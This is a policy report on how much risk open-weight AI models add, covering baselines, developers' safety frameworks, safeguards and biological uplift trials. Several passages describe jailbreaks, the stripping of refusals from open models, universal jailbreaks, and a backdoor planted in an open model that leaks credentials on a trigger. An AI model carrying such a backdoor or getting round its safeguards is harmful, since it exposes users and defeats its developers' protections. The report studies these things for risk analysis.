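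Most of the early warning would come from closed models. NTIA proposed that the government track the capability lag, the time between a capability's appearance in the leading closed models and its appearance in an open one. It called this lag the "policymaking runway", and officials would have to act before it ended. Testing the best closed models would show officials what open models might soon do, which would partly address the problem of evidence arriving too late.

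In 2024, governments seemed to have a long time to respond before open models caught up with closed ones. MIRI noted that Mixtral 8x7B, an open model comparable to GPT-3.5, came out in December 2023, 21 months after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in March 2022. Withers thought the lag might grow as training became more expensive and leading companies kept more of their methods and data secret. Hedlin cites a more recent UK government estimate of four to seven months for cyber capabilities. The two figures measure different things, so they don't give an exact rate of change. But NTIA took nine months after the executive order to publish its report, and a government working at that speed today could still be drafting its advice when a comparable open model came out.

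Testing closed models also gives officials early warning only where those models are ahead of open ones. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, many of the best biological design tools, including Evo, were open from the start. Those tools may have no closed forerunner to test. NTIA did say that closed models were only one of the warning signs officials should track.

The programme soon lost its political backing. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than six months after NTIA published its advice. NTIA had expected the US AI Safety Institute's tests of leading models to help with the monitoring, but that June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to encourage open models and gave CAISI the job of evaluating frontier systems for national-security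 risks. CAISI did some of the measuring that NTIA had wanted. In September 2025 it compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, with American ones and reported that DeepSeek's did worse, particularly on software and cyber tasks. DeepSeek's models also complied far more often with malicious requests after a common jailbreak, although that matters less for a model whose refusals any skilled user can remove. CAISI reported the gap in test scores, whereas NTIA's runway is measured in time. In July 2026 the administration complained about suspected copying by Chinese laboratories, which is different from the marginal risk that NTIA had proposed to track.

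## Which baseline should an open model be compared with?

NTIA's three conditions require an analyst to compare a new open model with the best substitute an attacker already has. Companies and researchers use several other baselines, and the choice of baseline can determine whether a model looks dangerous or nearly harmless.

The theft example shows how much marginal risk depends on the baseline. Criminals still make 1,000 attempts a year, and 5% succeed with the new open model. But suppose they were already using AI. With a closed model whose developer filters requests, 3% of attempts succeed, and with the best older open model, 4.5% do. A rival developer may also have published an equally good open model the week before.

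| What the thieves would otherwise use | Thefts a year without the release | Thefts the release adds | Marginal risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20 | 30 | $300,000 |
| Guarded closed models | 30 | 20 | $200,000 |
| Older open models | 45 | 5 | $50,000 |
| A rival's equally good open model | 50 | 0 | $0 |

Thieves with the new model commit 50 thefts a year in every row. Only the world without it changes.

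A limit on added risk therefore means little until someone chooses a baseline. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a rule that the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. If the limit is one point, the new model breaks the rule when compared with web search (a rise of three points) or guarded closed models (two points), but not when compared with older open models (half a point).

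### What an analyst learns from each comparison

Comparing a model with web search and textbooks shows whether it does more than repeat public information. Zuckerberg had this comparison in mind when he answered Harris, and the early biological studies used it. But few real attackers in 2026 are limited to search and textbooks, because anyone who can use a search engine can also use a chatbot.

Comparing an open model with closed models shows what changes when a developer publishes weights instead of selling access. The result depends on how well the closed models' filters work, as in NTIA's comparison. If thieves learned to jailbreak those models and succeeded 4% of the time, the release would add 10 thefts instead of 20.

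A developer who wants to know what one more release would change should compare the new model with the open models already in circulation. The baseline should be the models attackers would actually use, which may not be the best they could find. GovAI, a London nonprofit that studies AI policy, notes that bad actors may not know which model is the most dangerous, and that switching from a closed model to an open one can take real effort. Suppose half the thieves use the older open model and half still use closed ones. Then 500 attempts have a 4.5% success rate and 500 have a 3% rate, which gives 37.5 thefts a year. If everybody switches to the new model because it is easier to run, the release adds 12.5 thefts, two and a half times the figure in the table. GovAI also notes that two models with different strengths may help an attacker more together than either does alone. A release can therefore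 add risk even when an equally capable model is already out.

Some developers fix the baseline at a past date. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" biological threshold if it gives novices (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningfully more help in creating known threats than unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would. Because this baseline doesn't change, OpenAI can compare models it tests years apart. The result shows how much AI has changed the danger since 2021, but it is little help in judging what the next release would change.

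Other tests compare the model with a human expert. If a model answers laboratory questions as well as a virologist, it might stand in for a specialist whom an attacker can't recruit. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't measure added harm. Suppose a professional thief succeeds in 40% of attempts. The new model looks weak by comparison, but it still adds 30 thefts a year over web search because amateurs use it. Human scores can also mislead if readers don't know who the experts were or how much time they had. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, argue that meaningful comparisons between people and AI need more rigorous and more openly reported human baselines, and offer a reporting checklist.

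A company can also compare a new model with its own previous model, which shows what the upgrade adds, or with a competitor's model, which shows whether its own caution still makes a difference. The competitor baseline is the most disputed, and several large developers have written it into their safety rules.

### Baselines with and without AI

Jide Alaga and Michael Chen sort these choices into two groups in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems and might include only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. GPT-4 and Llama 2 both came out in 2023, so a baseline set in that year could include modern AI even if it is labelled pre-AI. OpenAI's 2021 baseline avoids this problem because it predates ChatGPT.

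The pre-AI baseline has the practical advantage of historical data. Murray and colleagues' estimates without AI rely heavily on how often similar events have happened and on case studies of past incidents. Nobody has a comparable record for a world with this spring's open models, because those models are only a few months old.

This method works less well for loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways that people can't stop. Murray and colleagues note that this risk has no baseline in the same sense, because it doesn't exist without AI. All of the risk counts as marginal against a pre-AI baseline, but a developer could use a post-AI baseline to argue that other companies' systems already pose most of it.

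The choice of baseline also affects how many participants an experiment needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 600 people in each group to tell a success rate of 5% from the 2% that thieves manage with web search. They need about 28,000 in each group to tell 5% from the 4.5% that thieves manage with older open models. A trial with a few hundred participants will usually show no significant difference from the older models, even if the new one adds five thefts a year.

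Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about stating which type of baseline they use. A developer that reports "low marginal risk" without naming the baseline may mean that its model adds little risk beyond that of a search engine, or only that it adds little beyond that of last month's best model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still lists the use of differing baselines as an open problem.

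### What the companies wrote into their rules

Most large developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the capabilities they consider dangerous and the protections each one requires. GovAI reviewed these frameworks in October 2025 and found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published one referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to their competitors' models.

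| Company and version | Baseline in its wording |
|---|---|
| Meta (February 2025) | All existing tools, including other frontier models |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Current tools and information, including current open models |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Publicly available models with weaker security |
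| Anthropic (May 2025) | The world of 2023, then competitors with weaker safeguards |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | The tools of 2021, then competitors with weaker safeguards |

Meta's test is the hardest for a model to fail. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and treats the risk as critical only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies publish equally capable models, neither model is essential to the scenario, so neither poses a critical risk under this test. GovAI compares this reasoning to the case of a worker who gets cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator can truthfully claim that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some countries would hold all five liable. GovAI also found it unclear how Meta applies its test in practice.

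Microsoft considers the "marginal capability uplift" a model gives beyond what people can already use, which explicitly includes open models. In the theft example, Microsoft would count 5 added thefts. Amazon looks for "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools, but gives only internet search as an example. Amazon would also count 5 if "existing tools" includes other companies' models, and 30 if it doesn't.

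Google DeepMind has changed the condition for adjusting its security to match other models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all six companies, quoted an earlier version in its mid-2025 survey of their frameworks. That version let Google adjust its security for a model much like other widely available ones that hadn't demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. By September 2025 the comparison was with publicly available models that have weaker security, and a record without demonstrated harm was no longer required. Google also dropped a sentence that made its adoption of the whole framework depend on whether other organisations adopted similar rules, though it still argues that many of its protections have limited value unless the whole industry applies them.

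Anthropic and OpenAI each use two kinds of baseline, for different decisions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge how dangerous a model would be without protections. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021 for biology, and with its own researchers' productivity in 2024 to judge whether a model speeds up AI research. Both companies allow themselves to consider competitors when deciding how much protection a dangerous model needs.

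Anthropic's provision for this began in 2023 as an emergency exception that applied only if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to act. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it also promised to stay more cautious than the other developer.

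OpenAI attaches more conditions. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the competitor's.

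That last condition is easy to meet if the competitor has published its weights, because almost any monitored service is better protected than a model on a stranger's computer. Most of the protection then comes from the requirement not to increase the overall risk. GovAI thinks companies will struggle to judge whether they meet that requirement, how capable a competitor's model is, and how well the competitor has protected it. Capability is easier to judge for an open model, since a company can download and test it. But the company still has to predict what criminals would do if a popular closed service loosened its rules, which it can't learn by testing the open model.

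Anthropic replaced its May 2025 policy with version 3.0 in February 2026, so the clause that GovAI quoted is no longer current. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document covering its legal duties in California and the EU, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework. OpenAI was still using it in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a new model had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold, but the rewrite may drop the clause on competitors.

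### Europe's distinction between theft and misuse

Developers of general-purpose models can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code separates security measures, which protect a model's weights from theft, from safety measures, which limit the harm the model does in use. On GovAI's reading, developers are apparently allowed to use open models as a baseline when they decide on security, but it is less clear whether they can do so for safety.

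There is a good reason to treat weight security and misuse filters differently. A thief gains little by stealing weights that are no better than those anyone can download, so expensive protection of those weights prevents little harm. Removing the misuse filters from a popular chatbot could do more harm, because its customers may include people who would never have found or installed the equivalent open model but would now get the same help from an app they already use.

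### The case for a moving baseline and for a fixed one

The main argument for a post-AI baseline is NTIA's point that a restriction can't undo past releases. Because the older open models are already in circulation, withholding the new one prevents 5 thefts a year, and a regulator who counts 30 will overestimate what the restriction achieves. A regulator who uses a fixed baseline can also attribute unrelated changes to the model. If thieves can buy better lists of stolen passwords now than in 2021, some of the extra thefts would have occurred without AI.

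Companies have another reason to prefer a moving baseline. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a developer holding itself to a fixed standard may fall behind less careful competitors, and may be unable to maintain the standard unless the whole industry shares it. The Forum represents the companies that would fall behind, but the concern is reasonable, because a careful company's safeguards protect fewer people if its customers leave for a less careful one.

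A moving baseline hides growth in harm. In the example, thefts have already risen from 20 a year to 45, but an analyst who starts from 45 never has to report that increase. The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep", and Alaga and Chen worry that each model could look safe by itself while the total danger became unacceptable.

A more basic objection is that competitors are a sound baseline only where one model substitutes for another. A thief who can download either of two equally good models will probably steal about as much with one as with both. Accident risks, however, add up. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a laboratory that alters viruses and whose poor security creates a 1% risk of starting a pandemic every month. If a second laboratory is equally careless, the monthly risk is about 2%, and the first still contributes about 1%. GovAI makes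 a similar point about chatbots that give bad health advice or worsen a user's mental illness. Such harm probably grows with the number of people using unsafe models, so a company that lowers its standards to match a competitor's adds victims.

Koessler and colleagues generally favour measuring marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but they find it unclear which baseline to use. They particularly worry that developers could excuse recklessness by counting models they expect competitors to release. Suppose two companies each plan to publish a dangerous open model. Each includes the other's plan in its baseline, finds that its own release adds no risk, and goes ahead. Both have followed the method, but the world now has two dangerous models that might otherwise not have been released. Anthropic's old clause came close to allowing this, since it covered a competitor that was "on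 track to imminently pass" a threshold. A baseline that includes only models people can already use avoids the problem.

Developers could depend less on any baseline by stating how much total risk they will accept, but few do so in terms that outsiders can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance for risk. Without a stated limit, outsiders can't easily tell when a company loosens its standards because a competitor has.

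An analyst who wants to know whether withholding one model would prevent harm should compare it with what attackers can already use. A fixed baseline is better for deciding whether a kind of model needs safeguards at all, or whether a government should spend more on defence, because the thefts that earlier models made possible still matter to those decisions. Alaga and Chen ask developers to state which type of baseline they are using, and a developer could also report both figures. In the theft example, it would report that its model adds 30 thefts a year compared with a search engine and 5 compared with older open models. An experiment of ordinary size could support the estimate of 30, but the estimate of 5 would have to rest mostly on expert judgement.

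## How much risk do open weights add over closed access to the same model?

To isolate the risk that open weights add, an analyst can take one finished model and compare what happens if its developer sells access with what happens if the developer publishes the weights. The model is equally capable in both cases, so any added risk comes from the control the developer gives up. Comparing a new open model with another company's closed one mixes differences in capability with differences in how the models are released.

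Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones: broader access, easier customisation, local use, no way to recall the weights, and no way to monitor their use. All five can make misuse easier, but they also reduce some harms.

### What changes when the weights are public

Open weights give access to people whom a closed service would turn away, such as customers it has banned. Some of them can't use the largest open models, which need a lot of computing power and expertise, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* expects well-resourced attackers to account for most of the misuse at the frontier. But lower prices can put open models within reach of more people. Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as the closed American models it rivals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking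 threat* (2026). Broader access also lets outside researchers look for flaws that the developer missed.

A skilled user can customise an open model to remove its refusals, and anyone else can then download the altered copy. CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which means edited to stop the model refusing. Further training on harmless data also sometimes weakens safeguards by accident. Altered copies can harm the people who use them, too. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes how researchers planted a backdoor in an open model from Alibaba, causing it to leak a project's credentials when a trigger appeared. But a business can also customise a model to be stricter than its developer made it.

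Running a model locally keeps data on the user's own machines. Hospitals and banks value this because they often can't send confidential records to another company, but it also lets criminals use a model without leaving a record with a provider. Local use also means that no provider can refuse a defender's requests. Hugging Face fell back on the open model GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 breach, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

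Open weights can't be recalled, which matters most when somebody finds a flaw after release. The developer of a closed model can fix the flaw for every customer at once, but the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version, which criminals who benefit from the flaw won't install. However, permanence helps scientists, because developers regularly retire old closed models and researchers then can't repeat their experiments on them.

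Developers can still monitor some use of a model after releasing its weights. Many people run open models on rented servers, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies which specialise in hosting models know which ones they are running. A developer could work with those companies to watch for abuse, but careful criminals would avoid them, so this monitoring would mostly catch careless ones.

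### The closed model's safeguards as the yardstick

The theft example shows how these losses of control lead to harm. Suppose no comparable open model exists yet, and 2% of the 1,000 attempts a year would succeed with web search and 5% with the new model's full help. If the developer keeps the model closed, its safeguards stop some thieves, who fall back on web search. The others get past the safeguards and receive the same help an open model would give them.

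| Thieves who get past the closed model's safeguards | Thefts a year with closed access | Thefts a year with open weights | Thefts that publishing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 20% | 26 | 50 | 24 |
| 50% | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| 90% | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In each row:

thefts added by publishing = attempts × share of thieves the safeguards stop × (success rate with full help − success rate without it)

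Publishing the weights adds little risk if the closed model's safeguards usually fail, and it adds more the better those safeguards work, even though the open model is the same in every row. The table assumes that every thief can run the open model. If only half could and the rest stayed with the closed service, each figure in the last column would halve.

By this measure, a company with weak filters can truthfully report that publishing its model's weights would add only 3 thefts, while a company with excellent filters has to report 24 or more. The first company's figure is low because its closed service already enables nearly as much theft as an open model would. Readers therefore need the second column as well as the last.

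The careless company's figure also holds only for its current filters. If it repaired them a year later, so that 20% of thieves got through instead of 90%, thefts under closed access would fall from 47 to 26. If it had already published the weights, the repair would prevent nothing, because the thieves would have their own copies. The risk that publishing adds over time therefore depends on the safeguards a developer could still build, as well as those it has today.

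Monitoring also adds to the difference. Suppose half the thieves get past the filters, but the company catches and bans two in five of them before they finish. Only 30% of thieves then get the full benefit of the model, so publishing the weights would add 21 thefts instead of 15.

### What tests of the safeguards found

Developers don't release the same model with both open and closed weights as an experiment, so most of the evidence comes from comparing different models. The evidence on open models is consistent. In a Financial Times test in May 2026, their protections came off within minutes.

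Some open models have few protections to remove. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

The US government's testers at CAISI got more mixed results in their *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, but none of 10 tasks that involved developing code to exploit a software flaw. Its refusals seem to depend largely on whether a request sounds malicious, and an attacker can easily leave out a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

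CAISI ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers with the built-in refusals in place. Its results therefore show the minimum an attacker could get from the model, but not what Z.AI's hosted service would block. They also can't show how much of the difference from closed models comes from openness. Z.AI could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse more, and a company with a closed model could choose to refuse as little, but openness determines whether an attacker can remove the refusals.

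Researchers at Anthropic tested the next version, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic makes Claude and competes with Z.AI, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. The result also covers only those simple techniques, and a determined attacker would try others on Claude.

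Other closed models have done worse than Claude at resisting jailbreaks. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which each work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Compared with closed access under these safeguards, publishing either model's weights might add less risk than publishing Claude's. The companies can patch jailbreaks they know about, so the added risk could grow again within days. Some closed developers also let customers fine-tune models through their services, which can weaken refusals much as fine-tuning an open model does.

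None of these tests measured what share of real criminals a closed model stops. A tester who fails with one set of techniques records the result and stops, but a criminal may keep trying for weeks or give up after an hour.

Strict refusals also hinder defenders. The safeguards that kept SaferAI from finishing its test are similar in kind to those that got in the way of Hugging Face's investigators. If a closed model refuses to help defenders as well as thieves, some of the thefts in the closed column happen because defenders lacked help, and publishing the weights adds less risk than the table suggests.

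Model size also matters. The Framework cites evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models, so the difference between the two success rates in the formula grows with model size. If closed safeguards stay equally good, publishing each new generation will add more risk than publishing the last.

### What monitoring caught

Anthropic (2026) describes misuse of Claude that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse, fraud and cyber operations. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the five biological case studies all involved researchers whose work could have had both peaceful and harmful uses. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users had already got around regional blocks and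 disguised the purpose of their research.

The first layers of protection therefore failed, but Anthropic caught the users because it could still see what they were doing. It banned the accounts, used the cases to strengthen its safeguards, and shared information with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. A test that records only whether a jailbreak works would miss this advantage of closed access.

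The amount of harm Anthropic prevented is harder to estimate. Its report covers the users it caught, and nobody outside the company can tell how many it missed. Some of the researchers may not have intended to build a weapon. Those who did could have switched to an open model after the ban and gotten weaker or equally good help, depending on which models were available that month. The case is good evidence that monitoring can work, but it doesn't provide a percentage for the table.

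### Stolen weights and copied abilities

The comparison so far assumes that a closed model's weights are never stolen or leaked. Anyone who got them would have a copy with no filters or monitoring, and the developer couldn't recall it. If there is a 10% chance that the weights will leak to every criminal who wants them, publishing them would add only 10% less expected theft than the table shows, or 13.5 thefts a year instead of 15 in the middle row.

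The possibility of theft probably matters less for ordinary crime than for espionage. A state agency that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, so amateurs would gain nothing from the theft. But the agency would already have the weights, so publishing them would add little to what it can do. A developer could therefore reasonably find that publishing a model adds a lot of risk from amateurs and hardly any from the most capable governments.

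A developer can also lose control by sharing weights with a limited group. Kapoor and colleagues use Meta's release of LLaMA 1 in March 2023 to show how hard it is to enforce restrictions on who may have a model. Once approved users have the weights, the developer depends on all of them to keep the weights private.

Distillation doesn't require access to a model's weights. A customer collects many of a closed model's answers and trains another model on them. The new model can pick up some of the original's abilities without its filters, and its owner can publish it. Anthropic lists distillation among the kinds of misuse it disrupted, so monitoring can catch some of this.

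A distilled copy comes later than the original and may be weaker. If the original refuses to discuss dangerous viruses, the copy doesn't learn those answers directly from it, but it may still learn the general programming or planning skills that make a model useful to a hacker. Distillation mainly shortens the time during which closed access prevents harm. If someone will publish a comparable copy in six months, keeping the original closed in the middle row prevents about 7 or 8 thefts in total, instead of 15 every year.

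### Removing dangerous material before training

Most safeguards on an open model work only until someone removes them. Refusal training, for example, teaches the model to withhold dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to undo the training. Developers can instead filter the data before training begins, removing documents on subjects such as the enhancement of viruses so that the model never learns the material.

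Filtering lowers the success rate with full help, whether the model is open or closed, so it acts on a different part of the formula from a closed model's safeguards. If filtering cut the thieves' success rate with the model from 5% to 2.5%, publishing the weights could add at most 5 thefts a year, even if the closed model's safeguards were perfect.

Z.AI and Concordia AI call filtering training data one of the most durable defences currently available. The studies they cite in the Framework found that models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models whose developers added protections afterwards, and performed just as well on unrelated tasks. "Unlearning", in which a developer tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, has had much worse results. It often hides the knowledge instead of deleting it, and researchers have defeated leading methods with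 very little further training on unrelated examples.

Even if filtering the training data keeps a model from learning a dangerous procedure, the model can still help someone who gives it a document describing the procedure or connects it to a search tool. Filtering therefore works best against novices who don't know what to look for. Researchers also haven't established which training texts produce which abilities, so a developer may remove the wrong documents or miss some that matter. Filtering is probably less useful against hacking than against biological weapons, because a model learns much of what a hacker needs from ordinary code.

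An attacker who has the data left out of a model's training can also train the model on it, as somebody did with virus data that the developers of Evo had left out. This is consistent with the studies of filtered models, which found that filtering makes attackers do much more work, without showing that it stops them. Filtering gives more protection when the missing data is hard to find, and Evo's was easy to find.

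Developers also have to decide on filtering before they train a model, so it can't protect anyone from models already in circulation. They can still choose how to release a model that is trained but not yet published. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened access more widely through its own service, and published the weights last. A staged release gives testers a chance to find problems while the developer can still act on them, but once the weights are out, attackers have the same access as they would after an immediate release.

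## What do experiments show about uplift for biological weapons?

The success rates in the theft example are invented. For biological weapons, researchers have tried to measure real ones with uplift studies, which are designed much like drug trials. Researchers can't let volunteers build a weapon, so each study measures something short of that, such as a written plan, answers to technical questions, or safe laboratory work that takes similar skills.

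### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about: novices if they fear that a model will make up for missing training, or biologists if they fear that it will speed up competent people. They randomly assign the participants to two groups, which attempt the same tasks in the same amount of time, but give only one group the model. If participants could choose their group, the more motivated and knowledgeable people might choose the model, and the researchers would mistake their advantages for the model's help.

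Experts score the results, ideally without knowing which group produced them. Researchers often report the uplift as a risk ratio, which is 2 if 5% of the control group and 10% of the model group complete a task.

In most of the biological studies, the baseline is a control group that uses the internet without any AI. The results therefore show what a model adds to web search, not what one more open model would add in 2026.

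Researchers also have to choose whether to test a version of the model that refuses dangerous questions, which is what an ordinary customer of a closed service gets, or one without refusals, which is a better guide to open weights.

### The planning studies of early 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise run for RAND, an American research organisation. Twelve teams of three played malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult, and wrote plans for a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

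Eight experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues multiplied each plan's biological and operational scores and took the square root, so that a plan with good logistics but unworkable biology would still score low. One team scored 4.5 for operations and 1.25 for biology, for an overall score of 2.37. A simple average would have been about 2.9.

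The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. None of the twelve plans was good enough to use. But with only twelve teams, a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval for the difference from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better.

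A team's members seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. The highest-scoring plan came from an extra team of people who knew language models well but had no background in biology. Mouton and colleagues credited its score mostly to diligent reading of academic papers. However, fewer experts scored that plan, and it skipped the discussion round that lowered the other scores. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to Google. The result for that model partly measures its refusals, so it is weaker evidence about an open model without them.

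OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that didn't refuse requests. Everyone had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and experts marked the answers out of 10.

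With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 respectively. OpenAI found no gain in originality or speed. Unlike the biologists, the students used the ordinary GPT-4 and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards, so the biologists' larger gain doesn't show that experts benefit more.

None of these gains was statistically significant, but that result depends on how OpenAI analyzed the data. Twenty comparisons at the usual 5% level should produce about one false alarm, so OpenAI applied a stricter standard to each of its many comparisons. It noted in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. OpenAI also argued that ordinary significance tests mainly guard against false alarms, whereas in a study meant to give early warning, missing a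 danger may do far more harm.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, advised readers to treat both studies as guides to better research, not as definitive. Both studies also assessed only written plans. OpenAI's team was surprised by how easily participants found dangerous instructions online, but noted that bioterrorism is rare. It suspected that laboratory access and practical expertise, which a written test can't measure, hold attackers back more than information does.

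### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied novices working in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks included measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells and producing a virus that laboratories use as a research tool.

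Participants received training only in safety and the basics of using a language model. They had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The control group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but the researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. The other group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them.

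To avoid choosing a measure to suit the results, Hong and colleagues registered their main one in advance: the share of people who completed all three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the model group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the control group.

The models may have helped with parts of the work. In the model group, 68.8% of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But on the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, and the participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

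The trial's main weakness is that very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had.

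### What the interval can exclude

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

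If 20% of novices can complete a task with the internet alone, the best estimate from the trial is that 28% could do it with a language model, but any figure from about 15% to 52% is compatible with the results. That range includes 20%, so the models may not have helped at all, though Hong and colleagues put the probability that they helped at about 86%. It also includes 40%, so the trial can't exclude a doubling. A fivefold or tenfold increase looks very unlikely for these models, these tasks and novices like these.

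The main result is also too imprecise to show whether the models helped or hindered novices. Of the novices with access to the models, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with models making novices about a quarter as likely to finish the core tasks, or more than two and a half times as likely.

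Hong and colleagues directly estimated that the models multiply the chance of finishing all three core tasks by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying the 1.4 estimate to each task and multiplying would instead suggest that the models nearly triple that chance.

Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, has also estimated the risk from lone attackers. His estimate assumes an elevenfold rise in the share of science graduates who could synthesise a virus. The trial would count against a rise that large from the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't refute his estimate, which concerns future systems that coach people through the work.

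These intervals account only for chance and for differences between the people and tasks in the trial. They don't account for better models, more practiced users, or software that connects a model to laboratory equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

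Tests on a computer show much larger uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biological problems. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where experts had been tested. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

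The low end of Zhang's interval nearly equals the high end of the laboratory study's interval. The most likely reason for the difference is that a novice at a computer can hand in what the model wrote, while a novice in a laboratory has to carry it out. An attacker would need to succeed at both, so a fourfold gain on computer tasks may do little to raise the chance of a successful attack if the laboratory work still fails.

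### Tuning an open model for the worst case

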